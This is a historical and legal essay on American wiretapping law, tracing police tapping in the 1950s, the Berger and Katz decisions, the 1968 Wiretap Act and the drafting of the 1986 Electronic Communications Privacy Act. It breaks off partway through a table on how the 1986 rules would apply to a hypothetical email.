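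Wiretap orders were easy to get. Prosecutors in Manhattan took most of their applications to two or three judges, and Dash wrote that a refusal was practically unheard of. William Rogers, an assistant district attorney there before he became U.S. attorney general, said from his own experience that "it's pretty easy". Hennings also reports Dash's testimony that officers would first tap a line illegally, then apply for an order only if the conversation was worth using in court. Judged by the orders, wiretapping therefore looked far more productive than it was. Private tapping was common too. According to The Nation, Hochman found that private detectives in 1950s New York tapped more lines to catch unfaithful spouses than the police did to gather evidence.

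Section 605 failed partly because it was so short. Congress had not defined interception or divulgence, so the Justice Department supplied its own definitions. Congress had also provided no lawful way to tap. An attorney general who thought a tap might save a kidnapped child had to give it up or find a reading of the statute that allowed it, and every attorney general found such a reading, except during Jackson's brief ban. The courts could exclude the evidence, but that did not deter agents who only wanted information.

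But New York's experience suggests that drafting was not the only problem. Its law included the procedure that section 605 lacked and put judges in charge of it, yet the police evaded that too. To work, a more detailed federal statute would probably also have needed a penalty that officers feared and someone outside the police who could discover violations.

### Deadlock in Congress

The *Nardone* rule did hurt the government in court, and this brought the issue back to Congress. In 1950 an appeals court reversed the conviction of Judith Coplon, a Justice Department employee accused of trying to pass documents to a Russian agent. The judges thought her guilt was plain. But prosecutors had not proved that their evidence was independent of their taps, and the trial judge had withheld some of the tap records from her lawyers.

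Members of Congress responded with bills to make such evidence usable. The four bills before the House subcommittee in 1953 differed mainly on who should approve a tap. One left the decision to the attorney general, and two required a permit from a judge. The fourth made evidence from the FBI's national-security taps admissible, including taps it had already carried out. Kenneth Keating, the subcommittee's chairman, complained that the statutes and rulings had left "the whole situation in a hopeless muddle".

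Brownell insisted that the attorney general alone should decide whether to wiretap. If agents had to go to court, he warned, a clerk, a stenographer or a bailiff might leak the application. The House Judiciary Committee accepted his position in 1954, but the full House amended the bill to require a warrant. The Justice Department then withheld its support, and the Senate never formally considered the bill. According to the Church Committee, Congress made no other serious attempt to pass a wiretap law until the 1960s.

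The department thus did more than anyone to stop the one bill that passed a chamber. It had less to lose from the bill's failure than its speeches implied, because it was already tapping without warrants and could go on doing so. The amended bill would have let it use wiretap evidence in court, but only under a judge's supervision. The National Lawyers Guild opposed legalising wiretaps at all, and Hennings rejected the claim that police could not do without them. Police and prosecutors fought any tighter ban, which Edward Silver, the Brooklyn district attorney, compared to telling him to keep "your horse and buggy system". Each camp could block the others' proposals, and most of them probably found the unsettled law a tolerable second choice.

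The best chance to break the deadlock with new facts came in 1965, when Senator Edward Long of Missouri opened hearings on surveillance by federal agencies. Harold Lipset, a private detective, showed Long's subcommittee a martini glass with a tiny recorder in the olive and a toothpick that served as its antenna. Near the end of his testimony, he played back his own opening statement. That June, President Johnson ordered federal agencies to stop intercepting calls except in national-security investigations approved by the attorney general. Hoover cut the FBI's security wiretaps from 76 to 38. One of his assistants later said he did so because he was worried that Long's inquiry might reach them.

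Cartha DeLoach, an assistant director of the FBI, and a colleague spent about ninety minutes with Senator Edward Long, whose subcommittee was investigating government surveillance. DeLoach suggested that Long issue a statement clearing the bureau. Long said he did not know how to word one, so FBI agents wrote it for him. It would say he was "fully satisfied", after "exhaustive research", that the FBI had not misused wiretaps or microphones. The Church Committee found no sign that the subcommittee had seen the FBI's surveillance files or questioned any of its agents. Ten days later Long promised DeLoach that he would not hold hearings on the bureau, and DeLoach reported that "we have neutralized the threat". In the previous five years the FBI had bugged a congressman's hotel room, tapped two journalists, and both tapped and bugged Martin Luther King Jr. There is no indication that Long's subcommittee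 ever found out.

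## Berger, Katz and the Wiretap Act, 1967 to 1968

In June 1967 the Supreme Court struck down New York's eavesdropping law and explained at length what was wrong with it. Six months later the Court abandoned the rule that a search requires a physical entry. In June 1968, forty years after *Olmstead*, Congress passed the Wiretap Act, which banned most private wiretapping and set out how police could get permission to wiretap.

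### The defects in New York's law

*Berger v. New York* began with a complaint about bribery. Ralph Pansini, who owned a bar and grill, told the district attorney's office that agents of the State Liquor Authority had seized his books because he had not paid a bribe for a licence. He then wore a hidden recorder to talk to an Authority employee, who told him that a licence cost $10,000 and suggested that he see a lawyer named Harry Neyer. A state judge let investigators bug Neyer's office for 60 days. Those recordings led to a second 60-day order, for another man's office, and after two weeks investigators had uncovered a conspiracy over liquor licences for the Playboy and Tenement clubs. Prosecutors agreed that they had no case against Berger, the go-between, without the recordings.

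The investigators had a judge's order for each bug, so Berger challenged the state law itself, and the Supreme Court agreed with him. Justice Tom Clark wrote the opinion. As attorney general in 1946, he had asked Truman to widen the FBI's wiretapping authority. He approved of the New York statute's requirement that a judge sign each order, then listed what the statute lacked.

The New York statute did not require an officer to name a specific crime or describe the conversations he wanted. He had to swear only that there was "reasonable ground to believe that evidence of crime" would turn up, so he could bug an office in the hope of hearing something illegal. He did have to name the person he would overhear, but this identified whose privacy the police would invade without limiting which conversations they could record. Justice Clark called this a "roving commission" to seize any and all conversations.

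He also objected to the length of the orders. Two months of listening day and night amounted to a series of searches on a single showing of probable cause, and the microphone recorded everyone who walked in, whatever they had come to discuss. A judge could extend the order "in the public interest" without new evidence, and the police did not have to stop once they had heard what they were looking for.

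The people under surveillance received no notice. Clark accepted that a bug works only in secret, but he thought the police should have to show special facts to justify the secrecy, which New York did not require. Officers also did not have to tell the judge what they had recorded, which left them free to decide what to do with innocent people's conversations.

Clark's model of a proper order came from *Osborn v. United States* (1966), in which two federal judges had let a witness wear a recorder to a meeting with a lawyer suspected of bribing jurors. The witness had described their earlier talks in a detailed sworn statement. The order covered one meeting, and investigators had to show probable cause again before recording another. Such an order was easy to get right because the witness was taking part in the conversation and knew what it would be about, whereas police who tap a telephone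 do not know who will call. In a concurring opinion, Justice William Douglas described a tap on one line that had picked up calls with the Juilliard School of Music, Brooklyn Law School, a dry cleaner, several restaurants and the Prudential Insurance Company.

Prosecutors insisted they could not fight organised crime without eavesdropping. Frank Hogan, the Manhattan district attorney, had told the Senate in 1962 that his office could not have convicted "top figures in the underworld" without wiretaps, and named nine of these figures. In rebuttal, Clark cited a poll of New York prosecutors covering 1942 to 1954, in which organised gambling accounted for about 11% of authorised wiretaps, and bribery and corruption for 10%. Almost half concerned larceny, extortion, coercion and blackmail. The rebuttal is weak because racketeers also commit extortion and blackmail.

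The Berger ruling threatened laws beyond New York's. Thirty-six states banned wiretapping in 1967, but 27 of them let officials do it with some form of authorisation. Clark left open whether any statute could meet his requirements, and wrote that if none could, the courts would have to exclude the evidence.

### The telephone booth

Charles Katz lived in Los Angeles and placed bets for gamblers in other states, keeping a share of the winnings. To avoid detection, he called from public telephone booths on Sunset Boulevard, as Iannacci recounts in *Katz v. United States* (2018). According to the opinions in the Supreme Court's *Katz v. United States* (1967), FBI agents watched him and learned that he used a booth at about the same time each morning. They attached a microphone and recorder to the outside of the booth and ran them only while he was using it. The agents made six recordings of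 Katz's half of the conversations, each about three minutes long. Once the equipment also picked up someone else, and the agents did not listen to that part.

Under *Goldman*, the 1942 ruling on the detectaphone, this was not a search because the microphone had not penetrated the booth. The appeals court upheld Katz's conviction on that ground.

Katz's lawyers argued that a telephone booth was a "constitutionally protected area", and the government argued that it was not. Justice Potter Stewart, writing for seven justices, thought this was the wrong question, because "the Fourth Amendment protects people, not places". What someone knowingly exposes to the public is not protected, even in his own home, but what he tries to keep private may be, even in a public place. The government pointed out that the booth was partly glass. Stewart replied that Katz had gone inside to keep out "the uninvited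 ear", so it did not matter that people could see him. Stewart wrote that anyone who shuts the door and pays for the call may assume that his words will stay private, and that to hold otherwise would ignore how much people had come to depend on public telephones.

The government also argued that its agents had behaved well. Stewart agreed, and said that a judge could have authorised exactly this surveillance. But the agents had set their own limits, and the Court reversed the conviction because no judge had checked their evidence beforehand, told them when to stop or learned afterwards what they had recorded. This part of the opinion is less famous than the sentence about people and places, but it mattered more to anyone drafting a statute because it meant that some eavesdropping orders would be valid.

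Judges took their test from Justice John Marshall Harlan's concurrence. Harlan agreed that the Amendment protects people, but he thought that the protection they get usually depends on the place. Under his test, a person must have shown an actual expectation of privacy, and the expectation must be one that "society is prepared to recognize as 'reasonable'". Anna meets both conditions if she shuts the door of a booth and tells Ben about the garage. If she tells him on a park bench, she may sincerely believe that nobody can hear, but Harlan considered such an expectation unreasonable. If she says it in plain hearing of a stranger, she has shown no expectation of privacy.

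A majority of the Court later adopted this test, and several justices have since attacked it. Kerr quotes Justice Clarence Thomas's complaint that it invites courts "to make judgments about policy, not law". The word "society" does invite this, since judges have no obvious way to learn what society thinks except by consulting their own opinions. Kerr, who treats an enclosed place as the thing searched, replies that the booth was a temporary "house", the caller's for as long as he had paid for it. This reasoning works well for a booth with a door but is less helpful to judges considering a record that a company keeps about its customer.

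*Katz* did not protect people who confided in an informant. Justice Byron White noted that the rulings on informants, including *On Lee*, still stood. After December 1967, agents needed a warrant to press a microphone against Anna's wall, but they could still send in a visitor with a hidden transmitter without one.

### Black's dissent

Hugo Black was the only dissenter. He read the words "persons, houses, papers, and effects" as Taft had in 1928, to mean things with size, form and weight, which excluded conversations. Black added that the framers knew about eavesdroppers who listened under windows, and could have mentioned them if they had wanted to. He also rejected Stewart's claim that later cases had eroded *Olmstead*. He thought the justices were rewriting the Amendment to keep it up to date, which would make them "a continuously functioning constitutional convention".

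He was largely right about the precedents. *Silverman*, Stewart's main example, involved a spike driven into a house, and the justices in that case had refused to go further than *Goldman*. His argument about the framers is weaker, because the Amendment lists no methods of searching, so the omission of eavesdropping proves little.

Black's best argument was that nobody can describe a future conversation precisely enough to satisfy the warrant clause, so the Fourth Amendment must not cover eavesdropping at all. The same premise could equally support the conclusion that eavesdropping is always unconstitutional, which was close to Douglas's view.

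*Berger* had set up what Black called "what appeared to be insuperable obstacles" to passing a state wiretap law. He dissented in *Katz*, but he thought that Stewart's majority opinion removed those obstacles.

### How Congress came to act

The two rulings weakened the deadlock described in the previous section. Before 1967 the police could tolerate unsettled law, because they could bug without a warrant and, in many states, tap phones with a judge's order. *Berger* put the state orders in doubt, and *Katz* made the warrantless bugs unconstitutional. Police who wanted evidence they could use in court now had good reason to accept a strict statute.

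G. Robert Blakey, a law professor at Notre Dame, had been on the losing side in *Berger*. The Supreme Court's list of counsel shows that he filed a brief supporting New York's law for the attorneys general of Massachusetts and Oregon and the National District Attorneys' Association. He also advised the crime commission that President Johnson had appointed in 1965, and lawyers generally credit him with drafting much of the 1968 statute. Clark's opinion gave him a list of the provisions it would need. *Berger* and *Katz* served "as a guide in drafting Title III", according to a passage that Solove quotes. (Title III is the part of the 1968 crime act that became the Wiretap Act.)

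The commission supplied the argument for wiretapping. Its report said taps had been "the mainstay of the New York attack against organized crime" until federal rulings interfered. It emphasised that racketeers used the telephone fairly freely and that their organisations were hard for police to infiltrate.

In *Wiretapping and the Crime Control Ideology*, Albanese (1980) argued that the Justice Department had manipulated public opinion to win support for wiretapping. As attorney general, Robert Kennedy had let the mobster Joseph Valachi testify in public about organised crime and had pressed for new wiretap laws. Albanese found more than twice as many magazine articles about electronic surveillance between March 1966 and February 1968 as in any other two-year period. But the Supreme Court decided *Berger* and *Katz* in the same two years, so the count does not show who caused the interest.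 The department also did not keep up its campaign. Ramsey Clark, Tom Clark's son, became attorney general in 1967 and said in office that electronic surveillance ought to be prohibited, a view he later repeated to the Church Committee.

Early in 1967, a ban looked possible. In his State of the Union address, Johnson called for an end to all wiretapping except in national-security cases, and Senator Long sponsored a bill to ban police taps. That summer, riots broke out in American cities. According to The Nation's summary of Hochman's account, conservatives promoted wiretapping as a way to prevent riots, using coded appeals to racial fear. Led by John McClellan, a segregationist senator from Arkansas, they added police wiretapping to a large crime bill that also offered grants to local police departments.

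On 23 May 1968 Long asked the Senate to strike Title III from the bill, but he lost by 68 votes to 12, according to the roll-call database Voteview. The House could have reopened the question on 5 June, the day a gunman shot Robert Kennedy, but it refused by 318 votes to 60 to send the Senate's changes to a conference committee, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 90th Congress*. It gave final approval the next day, the underground newspaper Fifth Estate reported in *Omnibus Crime Bill* (1968). Johnson reluctantly signed the act on 19 June. Murphy's *Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act* lists the wiretap title among the parts Johnson found particularly distasteful.

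Hochman thinks Kennedy's assassination made the bill harder to oppose. The assassination may have influenced the House, but the Senate had already backed the wiretap title by more than five to one in a separate vote. With support this strong, Congress might well have legalised police wiretapping even without the two rulings. The rulings' influence is clearer in the statute's contents.

### Berger's list and Title III

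Congress' *Public Law 90-351* (1968) contains a rule for nearly every defect that Clark had found, along with several safeguards he had not asked for:

| Subject | Defect in New York's law, according to *Berger* | Rule in Title III |
|---|---|---|
| Listed offences | Police did not have to name a particular crime | The order must concern a particular offence on a statutory list |
| Probable cause | Police did not have to describe the conversations they wanted | The judge must find probable cause to expect conversations about that offence, and the order must describe their type |
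| Necessity | Police did not have to show special facts to justify secrecy | The judge must find that normal methods have failed, or look unlikely to succeed or too dangerous |
| Time limit | Two months, renewable "in the public interest", with no duty to stop early | At most 30 days, ending sooner if police achieve their objective; each renewal needs the same findings again |
| Minimisation | The bug recorded everyone who entered the room | Police must keep the interception of unrelated conversations to a minimum |
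| Notice | None, and no report back to the judge | Notice to the people named in the order within 90 days of its end, unless the judge postpones it; recordings go to the judge |
| Suppression | Not among the defects | No federal or state court may admit an unlawful interception or evidence derived from it |
| Annual reports | Not among the defects | Judges and prosecutors report every order, and Congress receives yearly totals |
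| Civil damages | Not among the defects | Victims can sue for at least $1,000, plus punitive damages and legal fees |

The last three rules deal with the failures of section 605, the 1934 ban. State courts had been free to admit evidence from illegal taps, outsiders could only guess how many taps there were, and the Justice Department was unlikely to prosecute its own agents. Section 605 had made it illegal to "intercept and divulge" a communication. Title III makes interception a crime by itself, so an agent who tapped a line could no longer claim to be within the law by keeping the results inside the FBI. Disclosing or using what an illegal tap picks up is also a crime. Congress also banned the manufacture, sale and advertising of devices designed mainly for secret listening.

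State police could use the new procedure only if their state legislature passed a matching statute. Congress left national security aside, declaring that nothing in Title III limited the President's constitutional power to protect the country against foreign powers or violent overthrow. The justices had avoided the same question in *Katz*. White thought the approval of the President or the attorney general should be enough in such cases, and Douglas replied that neither was a neutral magistrate. According to the 1997 law-journal article *Communications Privacy in the Digital Age*, Congress did not set rules for intelligence wiretaps until the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978.

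The statute also set up a fifteen-member commission to study how well Title III worked over its first six years. Title III had no sunset clause, so it would stay in force whatever the commission found.

### A wiretap application, step by step

Congress put Katz's offence, sending betting information across state lines by wire, on the Wiretap Act's list of crimes for which a judge could authorize eavesdropping. If the FBI had opened his case in 1969, it could have asked for a court order to listen to his calls.

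The agents would have needed approval from the attorney general, or an assistant attorney general chosen for the purpose, before applying to a judge. In the application, an agent would have sworn to the details of the offence, the location of the booth, the type of conversation he expected to record and Katz's identity. He would also have listed any earlier applications involving Katz or the booth and explained why ordinary methods were not enough. The agents could watch Katz through the glass every morning, but they could not learn what he was saying that way. A careful judge might still have asked whether they had tried an informant.

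To grant the order, the judge would need probable cause to believe that Katz was committing the offence, that the microphone would pick up conversations about it, and that he was using this booth for it. Katz placed bets every morning, so the agents would want to keep listening after the first incriminating call. To do so, they would have to set out facts showing that more calls of the same type would follow.

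Congress answered Black's objection that nobody can describe a future conversation by having the order describe a type of conversation. This is only a partial answer, because officers have to listen to a call to find out whether it is of that type. The duty to minimise is meant to limit the harm. The agents in Katz would have found that duty easy to obey, since they had already confined their listening to Katz's brief visits to the booth.

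When the order expired, the agents would take the tapes to the judge to be sealed, and the tapes would have to be kept for at least ten years. Within 90 days Katz would receive a notice of the order's dates and whether the agents had intercepted anything. The people he had called in Miami and Boston would receive one only if the judge thought it right. At least ten days before his trial, Katz would receive the application and the order, and he could ask the court to suppress the recordings. On these facts he would probably have failed, and his conviction, which was overturned in 1967, would have stood.

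McClellan had also obtained an exception for emergencies. If a conspiracy involving organised crime or national security left no time to see a judge, specially designated officers could start listening at once and apply for an order within 48 hours.

### "Aural acquisition"

Unlike the 1934 ban, Title III defined interception, as "the aural acquisition of the contents of any wire or oral communication" by means of a device. "Aural" means by ear, so the ban applied only when somebody acquired a conversation as sound.

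Suppose Anna's bank sent her account balance from one computer to another over an ordinary telephone line. The transfer would have been a "wire communication", which in 1968 meant any communication that travelled at least partly over a telephone or telegraph company's wires. But a thief who copied the signals and printed out the balance would not have violated Title III, because he had not heard anything and so had not met Title III's definition of interception.

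Dialled numbers fell outside the statute too. The broad 1968 definition of "contents" came close to covering what a pen register reveals, but the statute required aural acquisition, and the device picks up no speech. The Constitution did not protect dialled numbers either. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), as Solove recounts, the Supreme Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the numbers they dial.

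In one respect the new law covered less than the old one. The 1934 rule had forbidden outsiders to intercept and divulge "any communication". In 1968 Congress narrowed that sentence to radio, because Title III now dealt with wires. As the two statutes were worded, someone who tapped a telegraph or data line and published what he found would have committed a federal crime under the 1934 rule but not under its replacement.

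The statute's definition of a wire communication as one carried "in whole or in part" by wire adapted better to new technology. It later allowed the Department of Justice to argue that Title III already covered many newer kinds of telephone, though the Department thought that cellular and some cordless telephones might need an amendment. The word "aural" could not be read as broadly. This made little practical difference while most private messages on the telephone network were spoken, but it left computer messages unprotected until Congress amended the definition in 1986.

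### Model statute or licence to tap

Title III gave callers more protection than the Constitution did. Solove points out that the statute, unlike the Fourth Amendment, does not make protection depend on a reasonable expectation of privacy, so a telephone caller does not have to convince a judge that he was entitled to one. Someone speaking in a room does have to meet a similar test, because Congress defined "oral communication" in words close to Harlan's. With its itemised findings, deadlines and remedies, Title III was also far more complete than the short section it replaced.

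Several of the Act's safeguards weakened in use. *Communications Privacy in the Digital Age* reports that Congress lengthened the list of offences from 26 in 1968 to 95 in 1996, adding crimes such as false statements on passport applications. Judges approved 6,598 orders between 1989 and 1995 without refusing one. They may have signed whatever they received, or senior officials may have already weeded out the poor applications. The evidence on minimisation is clearer. In one case, FBI agents listened to two of every three minutes of each call. They intercepted 8,126 minutes of a defendant's conversations, of which 223 were relevant to the charges, and the appeals court found no violation.

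The necessity and minimisation rules depended on judges' willingness to second-guess the police, and on the article's evidence judges seldom were willing. The reporting rule left less to anyone's discretion, and it is the reason these figures exist. Dash had relied on anonymous wiretappers to estimate what the police were doing in the 1950s. After 1968, critics could use the government's own counts:

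| | 1980 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Wiretap orders, federal and state | 564 | 1,149 |
| Average length of a wiretap | 21 days | 38 days |
| Average number of calls intercepted per wiretap | 1,058 | 1,969 |

Multiplying the number of orders by the average number of calls intercepted per order gives roughly 600,000 intercepted calls in 1980 and more than 2.2 million in 1996. Intercepted calls therefore nearly quadrupled while the number of orders doubled.

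Hochman concludes that Title III turned a disreputable practice into a routine one. According to The Nation, he found that warrants for taps and bugs increased fivefold in the years after 1968, and that police now use Title III wiretaps more than three times as often as in the 1980s and 1990s. By 2014, drug investigations accounted for nearly 90% of this wiretapping, although Congress had justified the law largely as a way to fight organised crime. The share of Americans who approved of police electronic surveillance with a proper warrant also rose, from 46% in the late 1960s to nearly 70% by 1974.

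The polls support Hochman's claim that the public came to accept wiretapping, though they do not prove that the statute caused the change. The warrant counts are weaker evidence that police tapped more. Federal agents could not get a lawful wiretap order before 1968, so the number would inevitably rise once they could. Some of the new orders must have replaced taps that police would earlier have installed without telling anyone. New York City's 480 orders in 1952 nearly matched the national total for 1980, not counting the thousands of unauthorised taps that Dash suspected.

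## Writing the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, 1984 to 1986

By the early 1980s a growing share of the traffic on American telephone lines was data rather than conversation. Banks transferred money from computer to computer, hospitals exchanged medical records, and companies sent electronic mail. The Wiretap Act of 1968 protected none of this, because it covered only the "aural acquisition" of a message, meaning acquisition by ear. In 1984 Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont thought this would be "relatively easy" to fix, but Congress took another two years, partly because the Act had other gaps.

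### What the Wiretap Act missed

Even ordinary telephone calls were no longer clearly protected. In September 1984 Roy Weber of AT&T told a Senate subcommittee that the telephone network now turned much of what callers said into ones and zeros, and might convert it back and forth several times during a call. Leahy, who was presiding, wondered whether the law covered a call that a tapper would pick up only as digits. According to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight on Communications Privacy* (1985), the AT&T lawyer William Caming replied that nobody could hear the older analogue signal inside a wire either, since equipment had to turn both kinds back into sound. He thought protection should depend on whether the caller was speaking to someone, regardless of how the network carried the words. This was a sensible reading of the Act, but the Office of Technology Assessment,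 which advised Congress on technology, was not confident that judges would adopt it. Its report *Electronic Surveillance and Civil Liberties* (1985) lists digital calls among those that the law did not clearly protect.

A cellular telephone sends the caller's voice by radio to a nearby base station, and wires or microwave links carry it onward. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986* (1986) is the main surviving explanation of the new law by its Senate sponsors. It treats cellular calls as already protected if any part of them travelled by wire. The Office of Technology Assessment considered it unsettled whether such calls were protected. Cordless telephone calls were easier to overhear, because a neighbour could sometimes pick up the signal between the handset and its base on an ordinary AM radio. A Kansas court had held that a person using a cordless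 telephone has no expectation of privacy. The court did not discuss the person at the other end, who might not know that a cordless telephone was in use.

The 1968 Act also covered only common carriers, companies that offer their service to the public, so it did not cover a corporation's private telephone network.

The Act also did not cover the numbers that people dialled. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the FBI wanted the company's help with pen registers, which record those numbers, and the company refused to give it without a wiretap order. The Supreme Court ruled for the FBI by five votes to four. A pen register does not capture sound, and the majority thought the legislative history showed that Congress had meant to exclude it. Caming told the senators that he preferred the dissenting views.

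### Miller, Smith and the company's copy

The Constitution did not fill these gaps, because the Supreme Court had recently narrowed its protection of information held by businesses. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), federal agents used subpoenas to get a suspected bootlegger's records from his banks. The Court held that the records, including copies of his cheques, belonged to the banks, so he had no Fourth Amendment right to contest their disclosure. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), police without a warrant had a telephone company use a pen register to record the numbers a robbery suspect dialled from home. The Court held that he had assumed the risk that the company would reveal them. Police then asked AT&T whether it would install pen registers without a court order, and Caming said it had refused.

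These two rulings created the third-party doctrine. Their reasoning resembles that of the informant cases, in which a person who confides in a false friend takes the risk of betrayal. That reasoning is less convincing when applied to a bank or a telephone company, since few people can manage without either.

It was unclear how far the doctrine reached. A bank has to read a cheque to pay it, and a telephone company has to use the dialled number to connect the call. An email company can deliver a message without reading it, just as a postman can deliver a letter. Since 1878 the Court had treated a sealed letter in the mail as if it were still in the sender's home. But email companies, unlike the post office, kept copies of the messages they carried. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that, after *Miller*, a customer might have no legal basis to stop a company from handing over its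 copy. The question was already in court. The government had subpoenaed both messages and account records from The Source, an early online service, and the outcome seemed to depend on whether the company was merely the temporary custodian of its customers' records.

Anna's sentence about the garage would therefore have had strong constitutional protection in a sealed letter and perhaps none in a company's computer. The Senate Judiciary Committee cited *Miller* for this danger. Congress's statute might be the only protection for stored messages, whereas in 1968 Congress had been supplementing a constitutional rule.

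### Leahy's letter and the first hearing

On 26 January 1984 Leahy wrote to the attorney general, William French Smith, to ask for the Justice Department's view of press reports that federal agents might legally tap computer messages without a warrant. The department replied in March that the Wiretap Act applied only when someone acquired a message by ear. Other federal law protected electronic messages only where the user had a reasonable expectation of privacy, and the department admitted that such distinctions were "not always clear or obvious". The Senate Judiciary Committee later described this exchange as the beginning of the legislation.

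At the hearing that September, Leahy said Congress could write a law for "any foreseeable technology". With the session about to end, though, he proposed to start by extending the Wiretap Act to non-voice messages, possibly as an amendment to a bill on computer crime.

AT&T supported him. Caming remarked that the law protected his wife's call to the grocer for a quart of milk but not a defence contractor's data. He suggested that Congress ban the interception of any message that its sender could reasonably expect to be private, whether voice or data, and whether sent by wire, radio, cable or satellite. This rule was about as technology-neutral as possible, but it would have left judges to decide case by case which expectations were reasonable, and the Justice Department had just said that this was hard.

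Users could have protected themselves with encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the intended recipient can read it, but few did. Leahy complained that defence contractors did not use it. He also recalled a call from Air Force One that was made on an open line because President Reagan disliked the scrambler telephone, so callers had to refer to Reagan by his Secret Service name, Rawhide. The Office of Technology Assessment considered encryption effective but too expensive and cumbersome for most people.

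### The five stages of an email

Leahy and his Republican colleague Charles Mathias introduced a full bill in the Senate on 19 September 1985, and Robert Kastenmeier and Carlos Moorhead introduced an identical one in the House. The Office of Technology Assessment published its study the following month, at the request of committees in both chambers. It identified five places where someone could obtain an email: in the sender's computer, on the line, in the recipient's mailbox, on paper if the email company printed the message for delivery, and in the company's files. The law offered little or no protection at most of these points.

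The agency gave Congress three options. Congress could protect email at every stage as strongly as first-class mail, by requiring a court order based on probable cause to read it. It could protect email more strongly on the sender's computer and in the recipient's mailbox than at other stages. Or it could wait for the market and the case law to develop. The agency thought "the time appears ripe" to act, and it saw drawbacks in waiting, because each court would decide only the facts of its own case and the rulings would not produce a national policy.

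Few federal agencies were reading email yet. Of the 142 agency components that answered the Office's survey, which left out the CIA and the National Security Agency, only one reported monitoring or intercepting email, and five more planned to. Police and prosecutors had almost no email interception practice to defend in 1985, which probably made a compromise easier than in the 1950s, when Congress debated telephone tapping and they had been doing it for decades.

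The study also warned about cellular location records, but Congress did not act on the warning. Cellular companies could tell roughly where a caller was from the base station that handled the call, and some stored this information for billing. Each station still covered too large an area to give a precise location, but the agency predicted that these areas would shrink as cellular telephones became popular. It suggested requiring investigators to get a court order for the records. The 1986 Act has a section on tracking devices, but it only lets a device continue to operate outside the territory of the court that approved it, and does not change the standard for approval.

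Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, asked Congress to bring television surveillance under the Wiretap Act, writing that "judges are not authorized to amend statutes even to bring them up to date". Kastenmeier introduced a separate bill on video surveillance, but the 1986 Act did not settle the question.

### Building a coalition

The Justice Department at first opposed several provisions of the bill, as department official James Knapp explained in *Statement of James Knapp on November 13, 1985 Concerning S 1667* (1985). Radio hobbyists also objected, because a ban on intercepting electronic communications could make it a crime to tune a radio. The House subcommittee alone held four days of hearings, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Electronic Communications Privacy Act* (1986). In June 1986 the sponsors in both chambers replaced their bills with new ones, and the Senate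 Judiciary Committee attributed its version mainly to the concerns of the department and the hobbyists.

The revised bill had a wide range of supporters, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), AT&T, IBM, Chase Manhattan Bank, the Electronic Mail Association, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Association of American Railroads. The companies had a commercial motive, since an email company that could not promise confidentiality had a weaker product than the post office. The Senate committee said legal uncertainty might discourage customers from using new services and businesses from developing them.

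*House Panel Votes to Modernize Curbs on Electronic Eavesdropping* (1986), a press report, describes a unanimous vote for the bill in Kastenmeier's subcommittee after the Justice Department, the ACLU and the industry had all endorsed it. Jerry Berman of the ACLU called the vote "a significant victory for citizen privacy". The Justice Department's *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 (P.L. 99-508)*, a list of the bill's documents, dates the House debate to 23 June and the Senate's to 1 October. The House accepted the Senate's text the next day, and Reagan signed it on 21 October. The Senate committee's printed report is good evidence of what the sponsors meant, but it is dated 17 October, after both chambers had finished with the bill, so other members cannot have read it in print before they voted.

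### The three parts of the Act

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA) has one part for messages in transit, one for stored messages and one for dialled numbers.

The part on messages in transit amended the Wiretap Act. Congress inserted the words "or other" after "aural", so that acquiring a message by any means could count as interception. It extended the law to private networks by dropping the common-carrier requirement. It also created the category "electronic communication" for data, email and most other messages that do not contain a human voice. Calls remained "wire communications" even when the network digitised them. At the 1984 hearing, Weber and Leahy had puzzled over whether a computer's "thank you" to a caller is voice or data. The committee decided that artificial voices were electronic communications.

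The Stored Communications Act (SCA), which was entirely new, made it a crime to break into a provider's system and read, alter or block stored messages. It barred providers that serve the public from revealing the contents of those messages, with exceptions, and set out how the government could demand them. The sponsors modelled it on the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, which gave bank customers some of the protection that *Miller* had denied them.

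For pen registers, Congress required a court order but did not let the judge weigh the evidence behind the request. This changed little in practice. The Office of Technology Assessment explained that the Justice Department already told its investigators to get an order before installing a pen register. Those orders required neither evidence of a link to crime nor a judge's review of the reasons, and served mainly to secure the telephone company's cooperation. The Act made this practice a legal duty and extended it to police forces that had not adopted it.

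### Email as the drafters knew it

In 1986 a typical email user typed a message at a terminal and sent it over a telephone line to an email company's computer. The company held the message in an electronic mailbox until the recipient dialled in to collect it. If the recipient was not a subscriber, the company could print the message and send it by post. Companies also made backup copies and, as the Senate Judiciary Committee understood it, often kept them for about three months.

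Few businesses could afford a large computer of their own, so many hospitals, banks and other firms sent their data to a company that stored or processed it for them on a distant computer.

Congress built the SCA around these two services. An *electronic communication service*, such as a telephone or email company, gives its users "the ability to send or receive wire or electronic communications". A *remote computing service* offers the public "computer storage, or computer processing services by means of an electronic communications system". One example was a company that processed a hospital's records. The terms describe what a company is doing with a particular message, so the same company can be both. The committee expected this, and noted that remote computing services might also carry messages.

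The Act required a warrant for a message's first 180 days only if an electronic communication service held the message in "electronic storage". Congress defined this as temporary storage on the way to the recipient, or storage by the service "for purposes of backup protection". Material that a remote computing service held for a customer fell from the beginning under the weaker rules for older messages, which allowed the government to use a subpoena or court order if it notified the customer.

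The Senate committee stated the 180-day rule without explaining it. Calabrese (2015) gave the usual explanation in testimony to the House Judiciary Committee: storage was very expensive in 1986, nobody contemplated keeping mail for long, and the drafters assumed that a user who left a message on a server for six months had abandoned it. This fits the practice of the time, since companies usually kept their backups for about half that long. The drafters did know about long-term storage, because the committee described doctors and hospitals that kept medical files in distant data banks, but they seem not to have expected people to keep their letters there.

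Abandonment is a weak justification. If storage was expensive, a message kept for six months was probably one that somebody wanted. The bank-records model suggests another possible reason. A message in transit resembles a sealed letter, but a copy that stays in a company's files for months begins to look like the business records in *Miller*, and a legislator who accepted *Miller* could think that a subpoena was enough. That would explain why protection falls with time, but not why the cutoff is 180 days.

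### Anna's email under the 1986 rules

Suppose Anna emailed Ben "The money is in the garage" shortly after the Act took effect in early 1987. Both subscribed to the same email company, and federal agents wanted the message.

| Stage | Where the message is | What the agents need |
|---|---|---|
| In transit | On the telephone line | A wiretap order, available for any federal felony |
| Day 30, unopened | Ben's mailbox at the company | A search warrant |
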